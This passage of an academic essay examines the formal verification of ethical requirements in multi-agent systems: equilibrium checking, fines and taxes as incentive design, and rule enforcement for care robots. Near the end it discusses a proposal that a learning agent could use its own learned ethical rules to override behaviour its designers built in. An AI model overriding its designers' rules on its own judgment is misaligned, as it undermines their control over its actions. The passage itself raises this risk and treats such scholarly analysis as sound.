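The memory needed to check a formula of linear temporal logic, the usual language for properties such as G¬collision, grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether such a formula holds in some Nash equilibrium, when the agents' goals are also general formulas, is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the problem. For n = 5 that is about four billion steps, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. This problem is harder because it involves strategies, which can react differently to every possible history, instead of single runs.

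Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) show that checking takes much less computation when the formulas are simpler. They use a fragment called GR(1), in which each formula means that if certain things keep happening forever, then certain other things do too.

| Agents' goals | Claim to check | Difficulty of "does it hold in some equilibrium?" |
|---|---|---|
| General temporal logic | General temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
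| GR(1) | General temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | General temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial for a fixed number of agents |

PSPACE-complete problems, such as the utilitarian test for plans, are still hard, but they are far easier than the problem in the first row. The restriction to GR(1) still allows "the ambulance passes first" as a goal, even though it describes a one-time event. The model needs a fact that becomes true when the ambulance passes first and stays true from then on. φ then requires this fact to be true infinitely often, which GR(1) can express.

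Brice's Leader question is co-NP-complete when the agents want the highest average payoff, whether rational behavior means a Nash equilibrium or a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Checking a plan for double effect is also co-NP-complete. The Leader question is undecidable when the agents have to keep a resource such as fuel from running out, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Partial information causes the same problem. Gutierrez and colleagues note in the paper on EVE that even whether an equilibrium exists becomes undecidable when there are more than two players and each has only partial information. Most real junctions have more than two drivers, each with only partial information. A program may still find an answer for a particular junction, perhaps by limiting how much the drivers can remember, but no general method will work for all junctions.

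The practical limits appear well before this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed their program on randomly generated games. In one set of games with three players and four actions each, finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total took almost ten minutes, compared with 0.08 seconds for the corresponding correlated equilibrium. With ten players and two actions each, the Nash search did not finish within the 30-minute limit, while the correlated equilibrium search took 1.2 seconds.

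Considering every possible behaviour doesn't always take less computation. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) studies whether a group of agents can guarantee both a temporal property and a minimum average payoff whatever everyone else does. Deciding whether they can is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

Najib's example shows that such guarantees can still be useful. Two warehouse robots must choose the same loading bay to carry a large pallet, and other traffic may block the aisle. Each delivery earns 4 points for one of two production lines, and each blockage takes 1 point from both. If the robots alternate between the bays and the traffic blocks them whenever it can, each line gains 4 points and loses 2 every six steps, so the robots can guarantee each line an average of ⅓ point per step. This works because a safety controller always clears the aisle before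 the next attempt, and nobody can offer a similar guarantee for all the drivers in a city.

All these methods need a model of how actions change the situation. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) do without one in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents learn strategies by trial and error. The program then runs the learned strategies again to estimate how often each agent achieves its goal, and searches for strategy changes that would benefit a single agent. Adalat and colleagues tested this method on eight games.

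The method can find an equilibrium that is good for a chosen agent, but one may exist even if the method doesn't find it. Adalat and colleagues say that this kind of learning cannot rule out every acceptable equilibrium. A moral check has a related problem, because it has to rule out every *unacceptable* equilibrium. Even if the learning process settles on the ambulance going first, the equilibrium in which the car goes first still exists.

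### Drivers who make mistakes

Real drivers misjudge gaps and get distracted. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) tests how well game theory describes such drivers. It compares 25 models with what happened at 43,765 decision points, using recordings of 3,913 road users at a busy city junction.

They consider complete rationality too strong an assumption for human driving. The model that fitted best was nevertheless based on Nash equilibrium without deliberate randomising, with errors added so that drivers are more likely to choose a better manoeuvre but sometimes choose a worse one. It fitted better than models in which drivers reason only a few steps about what others are thinking. The fit varied a good deal with the situation, so a model that works for one kind of turn may not work for another.

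*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) also models drivers with an equilibrium that allows for errors, in this case for two vehicles when one turns left across the other's path. It uses detailed traffic recordings to estimate how rational drivers are, and leaves encounters between more than two vehicles to future work.

Errors change the verdict on the taxi. A common formula makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λu), where u is the payoff the driver expects from it and λ measures how reliably the driver chooses the better action. If the taxi blocks the car's lane, the ambulance chooses between 2 and 0, so it goes with probability

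e^(2λ) / (e^(2λ) + 1).

This is 88% for λ = 1 and 98% for λ = 2. It never reaches 100%, so φ fails on some run and blocking the lane is no longer adequate. If drivers can make any mistake, however unlikely, the check is as strict as one against all behaviour, and the taxi must again stay in the garage.

The obvious remedy is to require φ only with high probability. Someone then has to make a moral judgement about how high that probability should be, such as whether 88% is enough when a patient's life may depend on it. An engineer would also need good estimates of λ for ambulance drivers. Identifying people's aims might be easier than modelling their behaviour, but predicting their mistakes requires the kind of behavioural data that rational verification was meant to make unnecessary.

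### Passing because there is no equilibrium

Suppose a photographer on a motorbike is chasing a politician's car, and each must choose one of two exits from a roundabout. The photographer wants to take the same exit as the politician, and the politician wants to take a different one. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so the game has no Nash equilibrium unless they can choose at random.

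This situation has no equilibria, so any statement about all of its equilibria is automatically, or *vacuously*, true. It is therefore true that the ambulance passes first in every equilibrium, but also that it never passes and that everyone crashes. A user who sees only the first result could easily mistake it for a safety guarantee.

EVE can first check whether an equilibrium exists. But if there isn't one, the user still doesn't know whether the taxi's program is acceptable.

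Brice calls this problem the "temptation of chaos" and gives an example in which Leader makes no decisions and always receives 0. The other players care about their long-run average payoff and have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so Leader's strategy passes a test that is supposed to guarantee Leader more than 1.

Brice's repair is to check Leader's strategy against responses that are *as rational as possible*. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. An ordinary equilibrium is the case ε = 0. The repaired check works in two steps:

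1. Find the smallest ε for which the other players have an ε-equilibrium response.
2. Require Leader's payoff to be above the threshold for every response of that kind.

In Brice's example, the smallest ε is 1. Leader receives 0 for every response that now counts, so its strategy correctly fails the test.

For players who want the highest average payoff, Brice proves that a smallest ε always exists and has a compact representation. A program can find it by repeated halving, testing at each step whether an equilibrium exists for a given ε. It then tests whether any response at that smallest ε violates the requirement. Each test is an NP problem, and the number of tests grows only polynomially, so the repaired check is somewhat harder than the original but far from doubly exponential.

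Brice compares the two checks for several kinds of game, and the repair makes a difference only for subgame-perfect equilibria when players want the highest average payoff. In the other cases, a rational response to a program with finite memory always exists, so the two checks agree.

To apply the same idea to the roundabout, suppose the photographer and the politician each get 1 for success and 0 for failure. Whatever they do, the one who fails could gain 1 by switching exits, so the smallest ε is 1 and every combination of exits counts. The repaired check then covers all behaviour, as ordinary model checking does. This seems right when no behaviour is more stable than any other.

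But suppose the modeller gives the photographer 10 for success instead of 1. The photographer could then gain 10 by switching when the two take different exits, while the politician could still gain only 1 by switching when they take the same exit. The smallest ε is again 1, but only the outcomes in which the photographer succeeds now count. If the politician's car is likely to crash when the photographer fails to catch it, the check would miss this. The repair compares one person's gains with another's, so the scale of the payoffs matters even when it doesn't affect what anyone would choose.

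The problem could become worse if software designs the strategy as well as checks it. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) distinguishes designing a strategy, called rational synthesis, from rational verification. A program searching for any strategy that passes the test might find one that does so by leaving the other drivers with no rational response.

Brice shows how Leader, with unlimited memory, could leave another player with no best response by rewarding that player more the longer it delays, but only if it eventually acts. The taxi could similarly offer the car a better deal for every extra second it waits, and nothing if it waits forever. Whenever the car plans to go, waiting one more second would be better, so it has no best response. The taxi then passes any test that checks only what happens when the car responds optimally, because there are no such cases to check.

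### Rational behaviour can be wrong

Rational verification uses equilibria to predict what other agents will do, but this doesn't imply that their behaviour is morally acceptable. For example, if the taxi stops out of the way, the car going first and the ambulance going first are both equilibria, even if the ambulance is carrying a dying patient.

Rational behaviour is easy to confuse with morally permissible behaviour because the literature sometimes calls both "correct". In the paper on EVE, Gutierrez and colleagues write that, in game theory, correct behaviour corresponds to rational behaviour. They mean that each agent does the best it can for the person who delegated a goal to it. An agent can be correct in this sense while pursuing a bad goal.

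Moral behaviour may not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Brice uses to introduce game theory, two prisoners each get one year in jail if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing, so both confess. If φ requires both to stay silent, it fails in the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if it held.

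None of these works applies rational verification to an explicitly ethical requirement. The closest they come is choosing between equilibria by how well people fare overall. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the total payoff and the difference between payoffs, while Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) use the total payoff and the payoff of the worst-off agent. These criteria correspond to well-known positions in ethics, so we can test them on the ambulance case.

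| Equilibrium if the taxi stops clear | Total payoff | Lowest payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Car first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |

Comparing the equilibria by total payoff or by lowest payoff gives no reason to put the ambulance before the car. The equilibrium with the smallest difference between payoffs is the mixed one, in which the ambulance goes first only 13% of the time and there may be a crash. None of the three measures includes what happens to the patient, which matters most here, because the patient isn't one of the players.

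A modeller could include the patient by raising the ambulance's payoff for going first from 2 to 20. The total would then favour the ambulance, but only because the modeller had already decided that the patient's life should count for that much. The car going first would still be an equilibrium, because the car's own payoffs would not change. To remove that equilibrium, someone would have to change the car's payoffs, for example with a fine, or the taxi would have to block the lane.

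Even the proof that blocking is necessary covers only what φ mentions, so it may not account for other morally relevant facts, such as the driver of the blocked car also taking someone to hospital.

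## Changing incentives so that rational behaviour meets a moral requirement

A city could fine the car for going ahead of the ambulance instead of relying on the taxi to block the car's lane. Rational verification checks whether the moral requirement φ holds given everyone's existing preferences, while *equilibrium design* looks for taxes, subsidies or rules that would make φ hold.

### A fine for going ahead of the ambulance

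Suppose the taxi stops clear of both lanes, and the car pays a fine f if it goes instead of waiting. The payoffs, with the ambulance's listed first, become:

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambulance goes** | −10, −10 − f | 2, 1 |
| **Ambulance waits** | 1, 2 − f | 0, 0 |

The city wants to remove the equilibrium in which the car goes and the ambulance waits. The car gets 2 − f in that equilibrium and would get 0 by waiting, so it gains by waiting only if f is more than 2. If f is exactly 2, the car gets 0 either way, so the equilibrium remains.

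With any higher fine, waiting is the car's best choice whatever the ambulance does. If the ambulance goes, the car gets 1 by waiting and less than −12 by going. If the ambulance waits, the car gets 0 by waiting and a negative payoff by going. The car will wait, so the ambulance goes. This is the only equilibrium, even if drivers can choose at random, and φ holds in it.

A fine that is too low can make matters worse. In the mixed equilibrium, the ambulance goes with probability (2 − f)/13, where f is the fine, because this leaves the car indifferent. A fine of 1 halves this probability from 2/13 to 1/13. The car still goes with probability 2/13, because that figure depends on the ambulance's payoffs. The ambulance's chance of passing first falls from 13% to 6.5%, although crashes become half as likely.

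| Taxi's action | φ in every equilibrium, no fine? | φ in every equilibrium, fine above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on first | No | No |
| Stop clear | No | Yes |
| Block the car's lane | Yes | Yes |

With the fine, blocking the lane is still adequate but no longer necessary. The fine doesn't change the taxi's options, so whether the taxi has to block the lane depends on what another driver stands to lose. A regulator in a city with the fine might approve a taxi that stops clear of the lane, but the same program might not be acceptable in a city without the fine.

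### Searching for the right incentives

Computer scientists have studied how to find such schemes automatically. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) uses taxes to influence players who each make a single choice. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies games that go on forever, in which players want the highest average payoff. An outside "principal" with a fixed budget can promise subsidies to particular players in particular states. The principal may want φ to hold in at least one equilibrium (*weak implementation*) or in all of them (*strong implementation*). Strong implementation also requires that an equilibrium exists, because otherwise a scheme that left the game with no equilibria would count as a success.

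At the junction, the principal could promise the car 3 points if both vehicles wait. Waiting would then be the car's best choice whatever the ambulance does, so the ambulance would go and the car would not collect the 3 points. They still count against the budget, because Gutierrez and colleagues define the cost of a scheme as the sum of all the subsidies promised. Their subsidies are whole numbers, so 3 is the smallest budget that works here.

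For requirements in general temporal logic, both versions are PSPACE-complete. Checking whether φ already holds in some equilibrium is also PSPACE-complete, so in terms of complexity class, finding a subsidy is no harder than checking whether one is needed.

One chapter of Hyland's Oxford thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), builds on Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, where each agent has a goal in temporal logic and always puts it ahead of reducing its costs. Taxes change the costs, so they can never make an agent give up its goal. Suppose the car's driver has the goal of crossing the junction. While the ambulance waits, the driver can only cross by going, so no fine, however large, will make the driver wait. The limit of 2 exists only because the driver in the original game is willing to trade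 the crossing against other things.

Hyland distinguishes *static* taxes, which depend only on the current state and actions, from *dynamic* taxes, which can also depend on what happened earlier. The difference matters because costs in this model are averaged over an endless run. If a driver cuts in front of one ambulance, is fined once, and then behaves well forever, the fine averages out to zero, however large it is.

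In one of Hyland's examples, the principal wants two agents never to enter certain states. No static tax can rule out equilibria in which they enter those states a few times, but a dynamic tax can do so by charging both agents 3 points at every step after the first violation. This is harsh, since the punishment never ends and falls on both agents even if only one was at fault.

Dynamic taxes can achieve more than static ones only when φ has to hold in all equilibria. Deciding whether static taxes can make φ hold in at least one equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete. Hyland leaves open the complexity of the all-equilibria version.

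A later chapter treats the designer as an extra player whose moves are the incentives, and uses a model checker to look for that player's strategy. It distinguishes *incentive verification*, which checks a proposed scheme, from *incentive synthesis*, which looks for one. Verification is 2EXPTIME-complete. Synthesis is also in 2EXPTIME, except when the incentives are dynamic and φ has to hold in every equilibrium, where the known method takes triply exponential time.

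This chapter's version for all equilibria doesn't require that an equilibrium exists, so a change to the incentives that leaves no equilibrium would satisfy it trivially. Brice calls this problem the "temptation of chaos". Anyone using this method should also require that at least one equilibrium exists.

### Two firms and a river

*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also appears in the thesis. Two firms share a river with a village downstream. At each step, each firm can treat its waste water and make a profit of 0.2, or discharge it untreated and make 0.4. Contamination rises by one unit if both firms discharge, stays the same if only one does, and falls if both treat their water. If it reaches a certain level, the river becomes permanently unusable.

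Without taxes, there is an equilibrium in which both firms always discharge and ruin the river. The regulator wants the water to stay perfectly clean. It can set taxes only in steps of 0.2, and a tax of 0.2 on discharging leaves a firm with 0.2 either way, a tie like the one at a fine of 2. The smallest tax that works is therefore 0.4. Since one clean firm is enough to keep the river clean, the regulator has several ways to apply it:

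| Who pays 0.4 for discharging | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 0.4 | Ruined |
| Firm 1 only | 0.2 | 0.4 | Clean |
| Both firms | 0.2 | 0.2 | Clean |
| Each firm in turn | 0.3 | 0.3 | Clean |

Taxing only one firm could be called unfair, and taxing both at once costs them more profit than necessary. Hyland and colleagues recommend taxing the firms in turn as both fair and efficient. I agree, but the firms in their model would be no better off by their own goals. Each firm's goal is that its profit should "always" be high, which in their logic means the firm judges a run by its worst step. Counting from the first decision, the worst step gives each firm 0.2 whether the regulator taxes them in turn or both at once. The argument for taking turns depends on average profits, which the firms' formal goals leave out.

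The two texts also define static incentives differently. In the 2024 paper, a static tax can depend on the current state, which records what the firms just did. In the thesis, a static tax is the same at every moment, so a firm pays it whether or not it discharges anything and has no reason to change its behaviour. The static taxes in the table work only under the 2024 definition.

### Drivers with habits

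The second part of the thesis drops the assumption of perfect rationality. Its agents weigh their payoffs against the mental effort of departing from their habits. In a game where everyone chooses once, the probability that an agent takes action a is proportional to

h(a) · e^(βu(a)),

where h(a) is how often the agent would take a out of habit. The rest is the earlier formula for drivers who make mistakes, with β in place of λ. As β grows, the resulting equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

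If β = 1, the fine is 3 and neither driver has a habit, there is only one equilibrium under this formula. The car almost never goes, and the ambulance goes 88% of the time, the same figure as when the taxi blocks the lane.

Now suppose the car's driver habitually goes nine times out of ten. A second equilibrium appears, in which the car goes 77% of the time and the ambulance almost always waits. The habit has the same effect as a bonus of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, for going. The city would have to raise the fine above about 4.1 to remove the bad equilibrium. A fine of 3 is more than enough for perfectly rational drivers, but it might change very little where drivers are used to pushing ahead.

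Hyland draws the same general lesson, that ingrained habits may call for larger or different incentives, and adds that an incentive can also fail because people don't understand it. Besides rewards and penalties, a designer can give people information, draw their attention to some features of a choice, or change their surroundings, as the taxi does to the car when it blocks the lane.

### Wrong guesses and unfair costs

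A city that sets a fine has to know what drivers want. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal has full knowledge of the game, including everyone's payoffs. If a driver who is late for work gains 5 instead of 2 by going first, a fine of 3 won't deter that driver.

One reply is to set the fine far above any plausible gain. Perfectly rational drivers would never pay it, because they would wait. But real drivers make mistakes, and a very high fine would punish them severely for misjudging a gap. It might also discourage a driver from moving forward to let the ambulance through, if a camera would record that as a violation too.

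People may also respond in ways the designer never considered. Hyland mentions governments that paid bounties for dead pests, which led people to breed the pests. A model checker would miss this loophole unless the modeller had included breeding among the available actions.

The costs of an incentive can fall unfairly even when it works. The fine at the junction is measured in payoff, but a city charges money, and the same sum matters less to a rich driver. A flat fine could therefore stop poorer drivers from going first while richer drivers pay it and still go first. A city could link fines to income, as some countries do for speeding.

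Hyland answers such concerns by saying that designers can add conditions to the formula they want to satisfy. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) adds social welfare to the temporal requirement. This is useful, but a condition on total welfare would not determine who should pay the tax, because taxing only firm 1 and taxing the firms in turn both give a total profit of 0.6.

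### Waiting because of the fine

A good incentive means that nobody has to rely on other people's benevolence. Hyland's thesis begins with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence, though Hyland accepts that benevolence motivates people too. Many people would still say that a driver who lets an ambulance pass only to avoid a fine has not acted well.

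I find this convincing as far as the patient is concerned. If φ requires only that the ambulance pass first, it makes no difference to the patient why the car waited. But if morality also requires the driver to care about the patient, φ is incomplete, and a fine can't make the driver care. Motive can also affect behaviour. If the camera breaks, a driver who waited only because of the fine again gains 2 points by going first, while one who cares about the patient still waits.

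Influencing people can also be objectionable in itself. One chapter of the thesis models how a principal can change someone's choice by repeatedly mentioning certain features of the options, without changing the person's values or beliefs. Hyland warns that manipulation can be hard to distinguish from helpful advice, and that effective incentives may reduce people's autonomy. A published fine seems less troubling in this respect, because drivers know about it and can object to it.

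The effect of an incentive may also outlast its enforcement if it creates a habit. With β = 1 in the formula, a habit of waiting nine times out of ten has the same effect as a fine of 2.2 points. This is enough to remove the bad equilibrium when drivers choose in this way, so a driver with this habit no longer needs the fine. Hyland leaves open when incentives create lasting habits and what happens after the incentives are removed. Even a lasting habit of waiting would not show that the driver cares about the patient.

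## Ethical rules enforced while a robot is running

Engineers can install software that overrides a robot's plans whenever a rule requires something else. This gives them more control than lawmakers have over drivers, who can still choose to go ahead of an ambulance and pay the fine. The rules have to be precise enough for a program to apply, yet readable enough for nurses, lawyers and patients to discuss. Researchers working on care robots often use SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

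### Rules with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed these rules to turn principles such as dignity and privacy into instructions for a particular machine. Developers, users and outside experts choose the relevant principles, match them to what the robot can do, and write simple rules. They then look for situations where a rule would go wrong and add exceptions.

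Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the rules a formal language with a few keywords:

- *when* introduces the trigger, an event such as a fall;
- *then* introduces the response, something the robot must do or must not do;
- *within* sets a deadline;
- *otherwise* gives a fallback if the robot misses the deadline;
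- *unless* introduces an exception, which cancels the response or replaces it.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the language for a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. In plain words, one of their rules is:

*When* someone is on the floor, *then* call emergency support *within* 4 minutes, *unless* the person does not assent, in which case do not call *within* 4 minutes.

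The exception is there to respect the person's autonomy. An exception can have its own exception. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, but if the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

### A fall and a fire

The home robot's second rule is to call emergency support within 2 minutes of the smoke alarm sounding. Both rules seem reasonable, but suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later.

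| Minute | What happens | Fall rule | Smoke rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person falls and refuses help | No call up to minute 4 | Does not apply |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Still no call | Call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The smoke rule's deadline arrives | Still no call | Call overdue |

If φ requires the robot to keep both rules, no action is adequate from minute 1 onwards.

Getir Yaman and colleagues' software finds such conflicts by translating each rule into a process, a small abstract machine that allows some events and blocks others. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker runs the two processes together, so that an event can happen only if both allow it. At minute 3, the fall rule blocks the call, and the smoke rule blocks time from passing until the call is made. No event can happen next, so the checker returns the events that led to this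 point.

Calinescu and colleagues say that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, and they describe the ban on calling as three minutes long, but the rule they print bans calls for four minutes. Under that rule, only an alarm in the first two minutes causes a conflict, because a later one leaves time to call after the ban ends.

They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call whenever the alarm follows the fall. The rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If the robot has not called after a minute and the person then falls and refuses help, the one-minute ban covers the rest of the time allowed for the call. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this conflict, so the two rules are compatible in the sense that some robot could always follow both.

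Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a stricter test. They look for any situation where the robot has not broken a rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking one. The slow robot would fail this test. Calinescu and colleagues also give the smoke alarm priority over the refusal while the robot is running, so the robot calls in this case.

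Feng and colleagues analyse all the rules together, so they can find problems they would miss by comparing two rules at a time. In one example, a robot has to call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of the call. The two rules are compatible, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If people want it to stay for at least half an hour, the rules are too restrictive.

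The same kind of analysis exposed a worse fault in the original fall rule. Someone who is unconscious can't assent, so the robot would not call for help for those who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to apply only if the person is responsive, which the robot needs a way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

Such faults are common. Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in nine case studies with 233 rules, about one for every four rules. Conflicts can also arise when consent changes during a task. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's new consent settings forbid outdoor tracking already under way, but stopping it would leave the patient's vital signs unmonitored.

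The checker's output can be hard for ethicists and lawyers to read. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu added a language model that explains each conflict and suggests repairs (*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, 2025). In a trial with two small groups, experts fixed two of four faulty rules by hand within the 25-minute limit, and all four with the language model. The trial measured speed and the number of attempts, but deleting a rule also removes a conflict, so someone still has to judge whether the repaired rules are better. Townsend and colleagues expect discussion to settle some moral conflicts, but think people may have to accept those that remain.

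### Bringing a robot back within its rules

A consistent set of rules is of little use if the robot ignores it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe software that applies SLEEC rules while the robot works. They divide the robot's possible situations into three regions:

- *Ethics-respectful:* no rule currently requires the robot to do anything.
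- *Ethics-critical:* at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the first region by doing what the rule requires.
- *Ethics-disregarding:* the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because the rules leave something out, or because it fails to do what they require.

A system is *ethics enforceable* if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations would bring it back to the ethics-respectful region.

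The critical region includes ordinary situations. When a patient is ready to exercise, for example, the robot is in this region because a rule requires it to greet the patient and start the session. A missing rule is more serious, because the enforcement software finds no rule that applies and cannot distinguish the situation from the ethics-respectful region. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore have to assume the rules are complete.

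The software works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. An enforcer passes the conditions to a formal model of the rules, which returns the robot's obligations.
3. An executor turns the obligations into tasks, and the robot carries them out in place of what it had planned.
4. The monitor picks up any changes and the loop starts again.

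The formal model in step 2 is the *enforcement model*. It builds on *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into classical logic. Suppose a rule has the condition C₀ and the response O₀, followed by two exceptions with conditions C₁ and C₂ and responses O₁ and O₂. The model chooses as follows:

- O₀ if C₀ ∧ ¬C₁;
- O₁ if C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂;
- O₂ if C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂.

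The second exception therefore counts only if the first also holds. This makes no difference to the curtain rule, because a distressed user who is dressed gets the curtains opened either way. But it matters for one of De Sanctis and colleagues' own rules, for when a patient stops exercising. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions (encourage the patient), unless it has already encouraged them (ask what the patient wants), unless the exercises have caused a physical problem (suspend the session and alert a nurse).

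Calinescu and colleagues describe exceptions differently. On their account, the robot follows the outermost exception, which here is the last one that holds. Working through both readings by hand gives these results:

| Patient who has stopped | Each exception needs the one before | Last exception that holds wins |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, no physical problem | Show next exercise | Show next exercise |
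| Too few repetitions, no physical problem | Encourage | Encourage |
| Too few, already encouraged, physical problem | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |
| Too few, not yet encouraged, physical problem | Encourage | Alert nurse |
| Finished, not yet encouraged, physical problem | Show next exercise | Alert nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when the patient only lacked motivation. They say the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. But a nurse who approved the plain-English version of the rule would probably expect it to protect every injured patient, including one who had finished the exercise.

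### The rehabilitation robot

The exercise rule is one of nine for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through diet and training at a rehabilitation centre. The others include rules on privacy, requests for medical data and waking patients for meals. Four researchers who have published on SLEEC rules, but no patients or nurses, reviewed the nine rules in interviews and suggested changes.

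To test the software, the team generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out which obligations should follow from each. The software gave the expected answer every time, which is good evidence that it applies the rules as the team defined them. The tests did not check whether the rules themselves are right. For example, showing the next exercise to an injured patient who had finished the last one would count as correct. The team also supplied the conditions artificially, so the tests did not examine whether a robot can tell that a patient is in pain.

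The delay was small, with obligations reaching the robot an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Running the enforcement model took less than 2 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest went on processing and communication between programs. These figures exclude the time the robot needs to reach a point where it can safely stop its current task.

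The team tried 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. The time for the enforcement model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rehabilitation robot has only about 23 clauses, so this is not yet a practical problem.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. That version did not yet implement deadlines or delays, which a rule about calling for help within four minutes would need.

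### Before operation and during it

Checking in advance covers every run of the model, including emergencies that may never happen. It can reveal that the fall rule and the smoke rule conflict before anyone is in danger. Software that checks only the current run would detect the conflict only after someone had fallen and the alarm was sounding. Checking in advance also finds moves that are harmless at first but lead to trouble later, like the grid robot's first move, which the consequence engine missed.

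Model checking can reveal faults in the robot's design as well as the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot keeps fetching ingredients for a meal after someone falls. The checker found a run in which the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

Checking during operation covers only the situations that arise, but it doesn't need a model of every possible one. The software can respond to a visitor doing something the designers never imagined, as long as the sensors detect it and a rule covers it.

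Some requirements are unsuitable for this kind of check. No monitor can observe a violation of F delivered, because the medicine might still arrive however long the ward has waited. Adding a deadline solves this, because the robot has broken the rule if the medicine has not arrived by then. A monitor can detect a violation of G¬collision, but only once the robot has hit someone, so the software has to act on an earlier warning sign, such as a patient less than half a metre away. Choosing that sign requires some understanding of how collisions happen, so enforcement still needs part of a model.

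Checks made before a robot runs can cover very large models. Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, modelled two teams of people and drones searching a disaster area. With 11 agents, the model had about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, and the checker evaluated 31 formulas in 9.5 seconds. In the paper, *safe* means that nothing bad happens, so a drone that climbs above 500 feet must begin its avoidance routine in the next step. *Controllable* means that people and machines meaningfully share authority, so a commander can take manual control of a drone unless it is avoiding an emergency or low on battery. For *ethical* decisions, the drone may take only the actions with the best consequences or, under another principle, only those with no harmful consequences. But the printed ethical formulas check only that the drone moves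 from evaluating consequences to the matching list of permitted actions, so a drone that valued a car park above the people in it could still pass.

### Agents that learn or meet strangers

The drone model assumes that its designers know every action and consequence in advance. This is unrealistic for an agent that learns, or for an *open system*, in which agents made by different people can join or leave at any time. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that such agents need to check themselves while they run. A proof made in advance shows that certain rules guarantee good behaviour, but it no longer applies once the agent learns new rules or goals, and repeating the proof after every change may be difficult or impossible.

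The hospital robot always waits behind patients, and the proof that it never hits anyone depends on its model having no transition from Approach to Passing. If the robot learns that squeezing past saves time, it adds that transition and the proof no longer applies. If another company's robot starts using the corridor, the model is missing the states that involve the new robot. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) also predicts that systems that learn during operation will need some checking while they run.

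Costantini's agents periodically pause to test conditions that their designers consider important. Each test can specify which past events make it relevant, what should be true over a given period, which future events would make it irrelevant, and what to do if it fails. In the corridor, the robot might check that it has stayed at least half a metre from people since it set off. If it hasn't, it could stop or replace its learned route planner with the original one.

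These tests cover only the conditions designers chose, so a learning agent can still go wrong in ways nobody thought to monitor. Costantini recommends combining them with checks before the agent runs. She also suggests that an agent could use ethical rules it has learned to block behaviour its designers built in. This would help if the designers had made a mistake, but the learned rule could itself be wrong. A care robot that had learned never to wake a sleeping patient might stay silent during a fire. Designers would therefore have to decide which built-in rules a learned rule may never override, and could check those built-in rules for conflicts before the robot starts work.

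## Systems that learn: risk scores and language-model agents

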